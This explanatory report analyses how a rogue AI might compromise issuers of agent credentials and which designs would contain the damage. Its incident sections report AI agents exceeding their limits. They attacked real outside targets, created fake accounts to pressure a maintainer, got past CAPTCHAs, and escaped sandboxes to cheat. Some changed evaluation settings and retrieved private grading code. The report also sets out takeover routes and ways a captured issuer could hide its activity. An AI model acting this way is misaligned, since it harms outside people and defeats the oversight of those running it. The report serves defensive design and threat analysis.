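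That margin would shrink if an AI found a better method, as has already happened with a different signature system. HAWK was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In July, Claude Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that people had missed during two years of review. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that recovering a key from the smallest test version now takes about 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, or about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it. NIST was still evaluating the scheme, so the discovery did not endanger issuers' existing keys.

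A more worrying disclosure came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but did not name the methods they do affect.

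Outsiders have tried to work out which ones. The NSA's guidance tells operators of classified systems to look for several methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that many websites use some of them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the list that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, including P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He considers RSA and P-384 possible stopgaps. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) cautions that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each type, so a method's absence from its approved list does not mean it is insecure.

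*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other hints. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was "broken", but noted that cryptographers may use this word even when an attack is still impractical. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

If Valsorda is right, the weakness directly affects issuers. Intel's attestation certificates use P-256, and the published examples for Web Bot Auth, the proposal for signed agent requests, include Ed25519 keys. A practical attack would let someone calculate the private keys without access to the issuer's systems. A rogue AI would need to obtain or rediscover the secret findings and have enough computing power to use them. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping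 with similar attacks. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies have backed the NSA's call for everyone to move faster.

### Finding a flaw in the issuer's software

An attacker does not need an issuer's key if the surrounding software has a flaw. A human researcher found the 2025 Entra flaw, which would have let an outsider impersonate almost any user. AI models have since helped to find a smaller flaw of this kind in AISI's own research platform. AISI had several models search a test copy of the platform over two weeks, and they helped to uncover a previously unknown configuration error that let attackers impersonate other users. AISI has fixed the error. The models were working with the platform's engineers, so the result does not show that the models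 could have found the error from outside.

Benchmark scores for this skill depend heavily on the age of the flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. On ExploitGym, it scored 42.4%. The lower scores are the better guide for an issuer that installs updates promptly. They are still worrying, because an intruder may need only one serious flaw.

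The issuer can use the same models first and can give them its source code, which an outsider may not have. Cloudflare used AI in this way in October 2026 to find which of its programs might accept eMudhra's weak keys. An issuer that doesn't run such searches, or is slow to fix what they find, loses this advantage.

### Deceiving staff or applicant checks

In late July 2026, AI agents in AISI's hacking tests acted against people and organisations outside the tests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

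In October AISI published a further account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. AISI's researchers had replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, even though it often said when asked separately that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they thought they were being tested.

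Here too, the conditions made misconduct easier. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had disabled some safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access and not explicitly told them what they must not do with it. AISI then paused its riskiest tests. It has since restricted internet access and begun monitoring the tests as they run, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

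Some sign-up checks would not stop such an agent. During the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six providers of domain-name or tunnelling services, which can make a private machine reachable from the internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from bots, in the process. An issuer that asked for little more than an email address and a CAPTCHA could give credentials to any number of false applicants.

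A CA's test of domain control is harder to cheat because it does not rely on anyone's impression of the applicant. An AI could buy a domain and pass the test honestly, but it would get a certificate only for that domain. To get one for someone else's domain, it would have to take control of that domain or divert the CA's traffic.

A rogue AI could achieve more by deceiving an employee, especially one who can approve resellers or reset administrators' logins. In 2026, human callers tricked staff at many companies into giving up their logins, and an AI that can write persuasively under several names might do the same. Nobody has reported an AI deceiving an issuer's staff. An issuer can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve important changes, preferably after calling the requester on a number already on file.

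### Acting from inside as the issuer's own AI

An issuer may use AI to write its software, check applicants or answer customers. An AI doing any of these jobs would already have an account and permission to use some of the issuer's systems. Access to a support system can be enough to harm customers. In Okta's 2023 breach, the intruder used files from the company's support system to take over customers' sessions.

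AI companies have already seen their own agents misuse internal access. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents escaped closed environments to cheat on tasks. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, that on 19 July 2026 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Those agents interfered with the system that judged their work, and the equivalent at an issuer would be an agent that altered the checks on applicants.

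The alteration could be very small. A missing underscore in DigiCert's software accidentally weakened one of its checks for about five years. An AI that maintained such software could introduce a similar error on purpose, then apply for credentials that the weakened check would approve. The signatures would be genuine, the logs would show ordinary applications, and staff would have no break-in to investigate. This route comes closer to capture than any of the others, but there is no public case of it.

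To take control of an issuer, a rogue AI would have to get past limits on what it may do and reviews of what it has done. An issuer can keep its AI away from the signing systems, have a person approve each change to the applicant checks, and regularly test those checks with applications they should reject. Review becomes less reliable as AI writes more code than people have time to read. A second AI could help review the code, but it might miss the same errors if it were built on the same model.

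### What offline roots, key modules and ceremonies leave open

A CA protects its root key most strongly. It normally keeps this key in a hardware module with no network connection and uses it only at a ceremony that several authorised people must attend. At the ceremony, the CA uses the root key to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys it then uses for daily signing on connected machines. A remote AI cannot reach a root key locked in a safe. If the AI misuses an intermediate certificate, the CA can revoke that certificate and sign a new one with the same root key.

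| Route | Offline root | Hardware key module | Ceremony with several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Protects the root key but leaves the daily signing keys connected | Stops theft of the key but signs whatever the issuing software sends | Stops the intruder from using the root to create intermediates |
| Flaw in the cryptography | No help, because the attack needs only the public key | No help | No help |
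| Flaw in the issuing software | Protects the root key only | Signs false credentials if the software requests them | No help with daily signing |
| Deception | No help against a false application | No help | The AI must deceive several people to misuse the root, but perhaps only one to get an ordinary credential |
| AI working inside | Protects the root key from the AI | Signs what the AI's software requests | Little help if people follow a faulty script, as they did at eMudhra |

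These protections make theft of a CA's root key the least likely outcome of an intrusion. They do much less against misuse of the issuing process, which was the problem at DigiNotar.

Many issuers of agent credentials cannot keep their most important key offline. An identity provider signs tokens throughout the day, so online software must be able to use its key. A key directory may not need to sign anything for each new agent, because verifiers accept whatever keys its server sends them. An intruder at either kind of issuer would need fewer steps than one seeking a CA's root key.

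### Whether stolen passwords would be enough

A rogue AI may have no reason to attack an issuer while most websites still accept someone else's password. On 29 July 2026, a configuration error let OpenAI models reach the public internet during a test that Irregular was running. CyberScoop reports that the models attacked a real website, mistaking it for part of the test, and at one point found and used credentials for it.

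An AI that stole a thousand accounts at different companies would also spread its risk, since it would probably lose them one at a time. If it relied on one compromised issuer, verifiers could shut out all its agents at once by distrusting that issuer. This objection is convincing for an AI that needs a few accounts for a few weeks.

It becomes weaker as the operation grows. Suppose the AI wants to keep k agents active for a period T. Each stolen credential costs it c in money or effort and lasts for a time t before somebody cancels it. The AI then needs about kT/t credentials, so theft costs

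k × c × T/t

Compromising an issuer takes a large one-time effort, C, after which each new credential takes almost none. Stealing credentials individually takes effort c per theft, and k agents working for time T with credentials that last for time t need k × T/t thefts. The issuer is therefore the easier target if C is less than k × c × T/t. Ten agents working for a month with month-long credentials need only ten thefts, while a thousand agents working for a year with week-long credentials need about 52,000. Nobody has published reliable values for c or C, so we can't use the formula to determine which target is easier today.

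The calculation does show that better security elsewhere makes the issuer a more attractive target, unless the issuer's own protection improves too. Faster revocation makes t smaller and tying credentials to hardware makes c larger, and both make stealing credentials more expensive. The issuer would also become a more attractive target if websites stopped accepting passwords from agents. The calculation also assumes that the issuer stays compromised for the whole period. If verifiers stopped trusting it after a week, the AI would have spent C on only a week's use.

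Control of an issuer would also give a rogue AI power over other agents' credentials, which stolen accounts cannot provide. It could revoke the credentials of a rival, or of the agents a security company uses to track it. Mass revocations would quickly attract complaints, so an AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to be selective, for example by delaying a few renewals and blaming a technical fault. Interfering with credentials is worth the effort only if services refuse agents without them.

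### What tests have not covered

AI systems have carried out several of the steps an attack on an issuer would require. They have broken into a real company, taken over a hardened test network, found new weaknesses in cryptography and passed some sign-up checks. The claim that an AI could combine these steps to take over an issuer and keep control of it is an inference.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether an AI could succeed against defenders over a long period. Zero Energy had no defenders and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in hours, whereas taking control of an issuer would mean deceiving its staff, auditors and customers for months. A simulated issuer with working key modules, a security team and a stream of ordinary applicants would be a much closer test, but nobody has published results from one. There is also little evidence about motive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were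 trying to do well on a test, and no published investigation describes an AI that sought lasting control over who gets a credential.

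## How the failure would spread and which designs would contain it

Nobody has reported a large compromise of an agent-credential issuer, so the example in this section is invented. In it, a company called Alder vouches for 40 million of the 100 million honest agents in a gated agent web. An attacker steals Alder's signing key and creates 100,000 false agents. The numbers illustrate how one quantity depends on another and are not forecasts.

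### From the first forgery to the last update

For the first 30 days, only the attacker understands what is happening. The attacker signs the false credentials on a private computer, so Alder has no record of them. They increase the number of agents with Alder's credentials by only 0.25%, and the attacker spreads them across thousands of invented operators.

A bank investigating a fraud then finds that an agent's operator does not exist. Alder finds no record of the agent and concludes on day 30 that someone else has Alder's key. The 30 days include time Alder spends looking for a simpler explanation, which took Microsoft ten days in the Storm-0558 case.

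Deciding to distrust Alder takes another two days. On the ordinary web, a few browser makers can make this decision for most users, but a gated agent web might leave it to thousands of shops, banks and payment companies. The first shop to block Alder would lose sales to competitors that still accepted its credentials, so many shops would wait.

Verifiers then have to apply the decision. Suppose 80% do so within a day, 15% take 10 days and 5% take 100 days. Experience with website certificates suggests that some would be this slow. Many operating systems copy Mozilla's list of trusted roots, and *No Root Store Left Behind* (Larisch, Aqeel and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that most of the copies were often months out of date.

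The copies also lose detail. A browser can accept some of a certificate authority's (CA's) certificates and reject others, but a copied list can only include a root or leave it out. When Firefox partly distrusted Symantec in 2018, the Linux distribution Debian removed the affected roots completely. This disrupted services, and Debian had to put the roots back.

A verifier's systems can also receive a revocation without enforcing it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* with eight gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before it uses a tool. Two relay servers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. They cut the connection between one relay and its gateways, then revoked an agent's permission. The relay acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the sender's records showed success. The four disconnected gateways received 112 of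 the test's 225 requests and still let all 112 through.

In a further test, a live AI agent chose each step. With the same fault in place, it made 344 requests after the revocation, and 145 of them changed files or database records. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 requests the agent made. The results do not measure how often such faults occur, because the researchers caused the fault themselves and the layout of the first test fixed the share of requests that got through.

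Liu and colleagues would count a revocation as complete only when every gateway on a fixed list confirms that it is enforcing the revocation, and separate records show that no forbidden action took effect during a set period. A company with eight gateways can do this, but Alder might not even have a list of the services that accept its agents.

### How long verifiers remain exposed

The time for which a verifier can admit false agents is

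exposure = detection time + decision time + update time

In the example, a fast verifier is exposed for 30 + 2 + 1 = 33 days, and one of the slowest is exposed for 132 days. The average update takes 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.3 days, so average exposure is 39.3 days. The slowest 5% of verifiers account for 5 of the 7.3 days.

Faster detection would reduce exposure for everyone. Average exposure would fall to 19.3 days if Alder discovered the theft after 10 days instead of 30, but only to 34.8 days if the slowest verifiers updated in 10 days instead of 100. In the eMudhra case, nearly all of the delay for browsers also came before anyone reported the weak keys.

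Short credential lifetimes are not included in the sum because whoever holds Alder's key can keep signing new credentials. Raskar and colleagues propose agent credentials that last less than five minutes. To keep 100,000 false agents supplied with five-minute credentials, the attacker would have to sign about 333 a second, which an ordinary server can do.

Short credential lifetimes would help if the intruder had used Alder's systems without copying the key. Once Alder shut the intruder out, the last false credentials would expire within five minutes, even at verifiers that never updated. But if Alder had to stop signing while it investigated, all 40 million honest agents would also lose their credentials within five minutes.

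### The dilemma of distrust

Blocking Alder would cut off 400 honest agents for each false one. If other issuers could replace 2 million credentials a day, the last honest agents would regain access after 20 days. That daily rate is about twice the rate at which Let's Encrypt's customers, most of whom used automatic software, replaced certificates in 2020.

Replacement could take far longer. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for registering agents, sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for the authority that checks applicants. At that rate, one authority would need about four and a half years to register Alder's 40 million agents. A real authority might exceed the target, and several could share the work.

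Verifiers could instead keep accepting Alder for 20 days while its customers moved, and block it afterwards. The two choices have different costs:

- If verifiers block Alder at once, 40 million honest agents wait an average of 10 days, which makes 400 million lost agent-days.
- If they wait, 100,000 false agents keep working for 20 days, which makes 2 million false agent-days.

Blocking at once therefore does less harm if a false agent causes more than 200 times as much damage in a day as an honest agent's absence. If an absence costs its user $1 a day, the threshold is $200. A false agent that reads news articles would do far less damage than that, while one that opens bank accounts could easily do more, so a newspaper and a bank could reasonably make different decisions about the same issuer.

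This comparison understates the harm of waiting, because the attacker can keep creating agents. If the attacker added another 100,000 each day, the false agents would work for 21 million agent-days in total, and the threshold would drop from 200 to about 19. Publicly announcing that Alder had 20 days left would also give the attacker a reason to hurry.

During replacement, the attacker could also exchange 100,000 forgeries for genuine credentials if a new issuer accepted Alder's credentials as proof of identity. The new issuer would need other evidence, such as control of the operator's web domain. People could not do these checks by hand, because at five minutes per agent, 2 million checks a day would occupy about 21,000 staff working eight-hour shifts.

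### Admitting everyone or no one

A service that can no longer rely on Alder has four simple options, with very different results in the example.

| Service's response | Honest agents locked out | False agents admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep accepting Alder | None | All 100,000 |
| Block Alder only | 40 million | None |
| Stop asking for credentials | None | All 100,000, plus any agent that never had a credential |
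| Admit no agents | 100 million | None |

A service that blocks every agent locks out 1,000 honest agents for each false one. The honest agents include 60 million whose issuers did nothing wrong. A service might still block every agent if its software could only admit or block them all together, or if it relied on another company to check them and that company's system failed.

An accident at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 showed how such a failure can unfold. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, which then exceeded a limit in the software that handles customers' traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). On Cloudflare's newer system, any request that depended on the bot check, from a person or a program, produced an error page. On the older system, every request received a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots turned away large numbers of people.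 Customers on that system who did not use the scores were unaffected. The main disruption lasted about three hours, and staff first suspected an attack.

The affected websites admitted no one during the outage because of earlier decisions about software and rules. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) quotes advice to separate applications so that one provider's outage does not spread, and to keep checking for dependence on a single vendor. A service that accepts agents could also decide in advance what each agent may do if its credential issuer fails.

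Admitting everyone keeps honest agents working, but if many services were known to drop their checks during a crisis, an attacker could reveal a few forgeries to start one and then get in unchecked. Courtney and colleagues propose a milder fallback. If the public log in their design does not respond, an agent relies on the remaining checks and records that it did so. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore weaken the check, much as attackers in 2011 could block browsers' revocation requests.

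### What a captured issuer could do without forging anything

An attacker who captured Alder instead of stealing its key could do serious harm with no false agents at all.

A captured registration authority could revoke honest agents on a pretext. Courtney and colleagues require an authority to revoke an agent's registration when it detects that control of the agent's domain has changed. The rule is sensible, but a captured authority could claim a change that never happened. The public log would record the revocation but wouldn't show whether the reason was true.

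Refusing an application would be even harder to detect. Suppose security companies run 500 agents to track the attacker, and Alder delays their renewals. Those 500 are one in 80,000 of Alder's agents, too few to affect any published statistic. In the ANS design, a new registration enters the log only when it becomes active, so the log has no public entry for an application that the authority rejects or leaves pending. A signed receipt for each application, with a deadline for the answer, would at least let an applicant prove the delay.

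A captured issuer could also falsify its records of who operates an agent. ANS keeps companies' legal names separate from their identifiers, so a company that changes its name can update one record instead of re-registering thousands of agents. Anyone who controlled that record could make thousands of agents appear to belong to an innocent company. Investigators would need evidence from outside the issuer, such as payment records, to discover the switch.

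### How the number of issuers changes the risk

Suppose each issuer has a 1% chance of compromise in a year. This figure is also illustrative, because nobody has enough cases to calculate a reliable one. If issuers fail independently, the chance that at least one of n issuers fails is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

while the chance that two particular issuers both fail is 0.01 × 0.01. The verifier's rule therefore matters as much as the number of issuers.

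| What the verifier requires | Yearly chance that an attacker can meet the requirement |
|---|---|
| A credential from the only issuer | 1% |
| A credential from any one of 50 issuers | 39.5% |
| Credentials from any two of 50 issuers | 8.9% |
| Credentials from two named issuers | 0.01% |

The same applies to the two independent audits that Raskar and colleagues let a verifier require. If the verifier accepts audits from any two of 50 bodies, the attacker can use whichever two fail. Naming the two bodies in advance makes the requirement almost 900 times harder for the attacker to meet in this model.

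The number of issuers has less effect on how many honest agents lose access on average. Suppose each issuer fails on average once in 100 years. With one issuer serving all 100 million agents, an average of 1 million agents a year would lose access. Fifty issuers serving 2 million each would have one failure every two years between them, which gives the same average. But each failure would affect 2 million agents instead of 100 million, and verifiers would hesitate much less to block the issuer.

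If verifiers require credentials from two named issuers, blocking either issuer after it fails locks out every agent that needs both. The chance of this happening in a given year is 1.99%. A verifier could instead name three issuers and require credentials from any two. An attacker would then have to compromise two issuers, and honest agents could continue if one failed. The chance of two failing in the same year is about 0.03%. Each agent would need credentials from all three issuers to benefit fully.

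These figures hold only if the issuers fail independently. If a tenth of each issuer's 1% risk comes from software that both use, so that one flaw compromises both, the chance of a double failure rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. If half of the risk is shared, it rises to about 0.5%, and the second issuer provides little more protection than halving the first issuer's risk would.

Separate issuers can share a weakness that is hard to see from outside. Sectigo and eMudhra both certified eMudhra's weak keys, so a rule that required certificates from two CAs would have accepted them. Courtney and colleagues make P-256 signatures the default in ANS, though they require software to be able to switch to another method. If Valsorda is right that P-256 is weak, issuers that use it could all fail together, even if they have different owners, staff and buildings.

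Shared staff or software would have a similar effect. If two issuers hired the same contractor to check applicants, one deceived employee could approve the same false agent for both. Two issuers that used the same AI model for those checks might be fooled by the same trick. Issuers can also vouch for one another, as Raskar and colleagues propose for separate groups of issuers. A verifier that had blocked Alder might then still accept its agents through another issuer's signature, as browsers could with DigiNotar's certificates.

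An attacker can also choose the weakest of the 50 issuers, so using one average probability of compromise for all of them makes a long list look safer than it is. A verifier that wants independent issuers has to ask about their software, suppliers and signing methods, and few shops could do that.

### Public logs

A public log would shorten detection. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes recording the creation, updating and revocation of agents' identities in a Merkle tree, as Certificate Transparency (CT) does for website certificates. ANS works out such a log in more detail:

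1. The registration authority confirms that the applicant controls a web domain.
2. It sends a signed record of the registration to the log.
3. The log's operator adds the record to a Merkle tree and signs the new root hash.
4. A copy of the root hash also goes to a separate distributed ledger, which fixes its date.

Someone who stole the log's signing key could sign a false root hash but could not insert it into the ledger's past, so they could not backdate false agents. However, one company may run both the authority and the log, and Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that two colluding operators could defeat the cross-checks. They offer the ledger as one of the main remedies. It would expose a rewritten history, but the colluding operators could still add new false agents under the current date.

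A log is also better at exposing agents that impersonate a real organization than agents with invented identities. If the attacker registered a false agent under a bank's domain, the bank could find the entry and complain, but no victim would be watching for agents under newly bought domains. Alder's 100,000 false agents would add about 3,300 entries a day. If each of its honest agents registered a new version once a month, those entries would be hard to notice among 1.3 million genuine ones a day.

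A log could make distrusting the issuer less disruptive, because verifiers could keep accepting agents logged before the theft, as Chrome did with Entrust's older certificates. If 90% of Alder's agents had credentials from before the theft, only 4 million would need new ones, which would take two days instead of 20. If credentials lasted only five minutes, every valid one would date from after the theft, so the log would also have to record each agent's original registration.

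The main drawback is reduced privacy. ANS requires a new registration whenever an agent's software changes, so competitors could see which agents a company runs and how often it updates them. The delay should be small. The draft's targets are a median of under half a second to add a record and under two minutes to activate an agent.

### Split signing keys

An issuer can divide its private key so that no single machine ever holds all of it. In a simple version for an elliptic-curve key, two machines hold random numbers d1 and d2, and the private key is their sum. The public key is then

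Q = (d1 + d2)G = d1G + d2G

Each machine can calculate its part of Q without revealing its secret number. With a suitable protocol, the machines can also produce a signature together without assembling the private key. Other versions let any two of three machines sign, so the issuer can keep signing if one fails.

ANS separates some powers in a simpler way. The key that signs the log's root hashes is not on the log's server. A different organisation may run the CA that signs agents' certificates. The registration authority has no permission to change the domain record that holds the fingerprint of a website's certificate, so an intruder there could not forge both the certificate and its fingerprint.

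Splitting a signing key into shares held on several machines protects it from theft, but the machines might still sign a false application automatically, as DigiNotar's hardware module did for its intruder. To prevent this, each machine's operator would have to check applications separately. These checks would delay credentials, and the issuer would have to stop signing if too many machines were offline. If separate organisations held the shares, enough of them together could also block an honest applicant.

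### Limits on what an issuer may certify

A compromised issuer can do less damage if its powers are narrow. A certificate authority (CA)'s certificate can restrict the domain names that certificates below it may contain. In 2022, Larisch and colleagues found such restrictions in none of the 140 roots they examined from Mozilla's list and in only 31 of 776 intermediate certificates. Software makers took about two decades to support these restrictions widely, so CAs had little reason to use them.

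Browser makers have themselves imposed limits on certificate issuers after failures. In 2013 Google discovered that a certificate issued under the root of ANSSI, a French government agency, had led to a false certificate for Google's domains. Google and Mozilla later restricted that root to French government domains.

Larisch and colleagues propose limiting what each CA can do before anything goes wrong. Browser makers would attach a small program to each root that rejects certificates outside the CA's normal business. An earlier study found that 90% of CAs issued certificates for no more than ten top-level domains, such as .com or .fr, so such limits would often disrupt little existing business. Operating systems could subscribe to the same programs, which would also reduce delays in updating copied root lists. The subscription service would itself become an attractive target, because someone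 who controlled it could distribute false roots.

Alder could divide its agents into 20 groups of 2 million, each with its own key and restricted to one type of business. If the attacker stole one group's key and created 100,000 false agents, blocking that group would cut off 20 honest agents for each false one, compared with 400 if all groups were blocked. Reissuing the group's credentials would take one day. But the groups would need separate systems and logins, which DigiNotar's CA servers lacked.

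Narrow limits exclude anyone who does not fit the categories. A new type of agent would have to wait for a rule change, which established companies could lobby against. Larisch and colleagues also ask whether browser makers should have the power to restrict a CA that has broken no rule.

### Rehearsed replacement

Agents could hold a spare credential from a second issuer and practise switching to it. If 90% of Alder's agents had a working spare, 36 million could switch on the day verifiers blocked Alder, and the other 4 million would wait no more than two days. Verifiers could then block Alder sooner, instead of continuing to accept false agents to avoid 20 days of disruption.

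Each agent's spare credential, from a second issuer, has to be ready before the crisis, because many customers may be unable to replace a credential quickly, as DigiCert found in 2024. Services could regularly reject one issuer's credentials for an hour to find out which agents could not switch, though this would lock those agents out for the hour.

A spare issuer gives the attacker a second target. If verifiers accept either issuer, the yearly chance of a compromise rises from 1% to 1.99%. Operators also have to pay two issuers and perhaps give identity documents to both. Small operators might skip the spare, and would then be locked out if their only issuer were compromised.

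### Limits on spending and actions

A verifier can limit what agents do as well as which agents it admits. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends capping spending, asking the person for fresh confirmation, issuing a receipt and providing a way to undo the action. Businesses could use these safeguards even with agents that carry no credential, which Loosemore expects to be common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends that a person approve any irreversible or high-value transaction.

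Tests of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* support limits of this kind. One of its rules lets an agent from one organisation read another organisation's data but not change it. With identity checks in place, the design stopped 16% of unauthorised changes before the rules on actions were added and 71% afterwards. The agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with all the protections as with none (92% and 91%). Some attacks still succeeded because each rule applied only to the exact action it described. The tests used agents with valid identities, which a compromised issuer would also supply.

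Capping each agent's spending is not enough, because an attacker with an issuer's key can create any number of agents. If a shop lets each agent spend $50 a day, 100,000 false agents from Alder could spend $5 million a day. The shop could cap total spending by all new agents at $100,000 a day. That would limit the loss however many agents the attacker created, but once the false agents had reached the cap, honest new agents would have to wait.

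Confirmation has a similar gap. If a false agent claims to act for an existing customer, the bank can check with that customer through its own app, but if the attacker has invented the customer too, the attacker will answer the request. Confirmation therefore protects people who already have accounts better than it protects services that accept strangers.

Undoing an action takes time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends cancellation periods for high-value agreements but warns that they work "only at human speed". If each of Alder's false agents made ten purchases before anyone noticed, a thousand employees each handling 50 disputes a day would need 20 days to clear them. Cancellation also cannot recover private data that an agent has copied.

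### Three views on where to place trust

*A few well-guarded issuers.* Supporters of a small number of issuers can point out that the 1% figure is not fixed, because a large issuer can afford round-the-clock monitoring, specialist staff and constant attempts to break into its own systems. To keep the yearly chance that at least one of 50 issuers fails to 1%, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.02%, which small companies are unlikely to achieve. The work may also demand expertise, since *AgentDID* calls for qualified issuers to verify whether an agent complies with rules such as data-protection law. Auditors can examine three issuers more thoroughly than 50, and three can agree on an emergency response within hours.

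The weakness of blocking a compromised issuer is that it would also cut off the 40 million honest agents. The larger an issuer becomes, the harder it is for verifiers to block it, as Google found with Symantec, and the issuer knows this. A dominant issuer would also be the most useful one to capture, because agents it refused to credential would have few alternatives.

*Many independent issuers.* People who prefer many issuers can argue that the threat of distrust only works if verifiers can realistically carry it out. They could block an issuer with 2 million agents and replace its credentials in a day. In the *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tests, letting organisations refuse a partner they knew to be compromised raised the share of such attacks stopped from 37% to 93%. If one issuer unfairly refused an applicant, the applicant could go to another, so no single issuer could keep the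 security companies' agents out.

Having many issuers is safer in this way only if verifiers don't accept all of them for everything. A shop that accepts credentials from any of 50 issuers has a 39.5% chance each year of relying on at least one compromised issuer. Named pairs remove most of that risk, but agents then need credentials from the same few issuers that verifiers name, so the market may shrink back to a handful.

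Limits on actions apply when an agent tries to do something. Identity checks happen at particular moments, such as when an agent registers or asks for access, and Otsuka and colleagues note that they do not establish whether its behaviour stays consistent in between. Limits on actions work against a false agent, a hijacked honest one and a program using a customer's password. The verifier can enforce them without waiting for an issuer to admit a problem, which gives them an advantage during the 30 days when nobody knows that Alder's key is missing.

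They are the best protection for that period, but they cannot replace credentials. A cap on new agents works only if there is a way to tell which agents are new. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that records of past conduct have the same problem, because an agent that can return under a new identity leaves its bad record behind. After an agent does harm, investigators also need to know who operated it.

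The sensible mixture depends on how easily a service can reverse a mistake. A bank might let an agent with a credential from any recognised issuer look up public interest rates, but require one from a named issuer before showing an account balance. For a large transfer, it could require credentials from two named issuers and the customer's confirmation in the bank's own app. If Alder failed, the bank could suspend transfers by agents that depended on Alder's credential and still let them look up interest rates.
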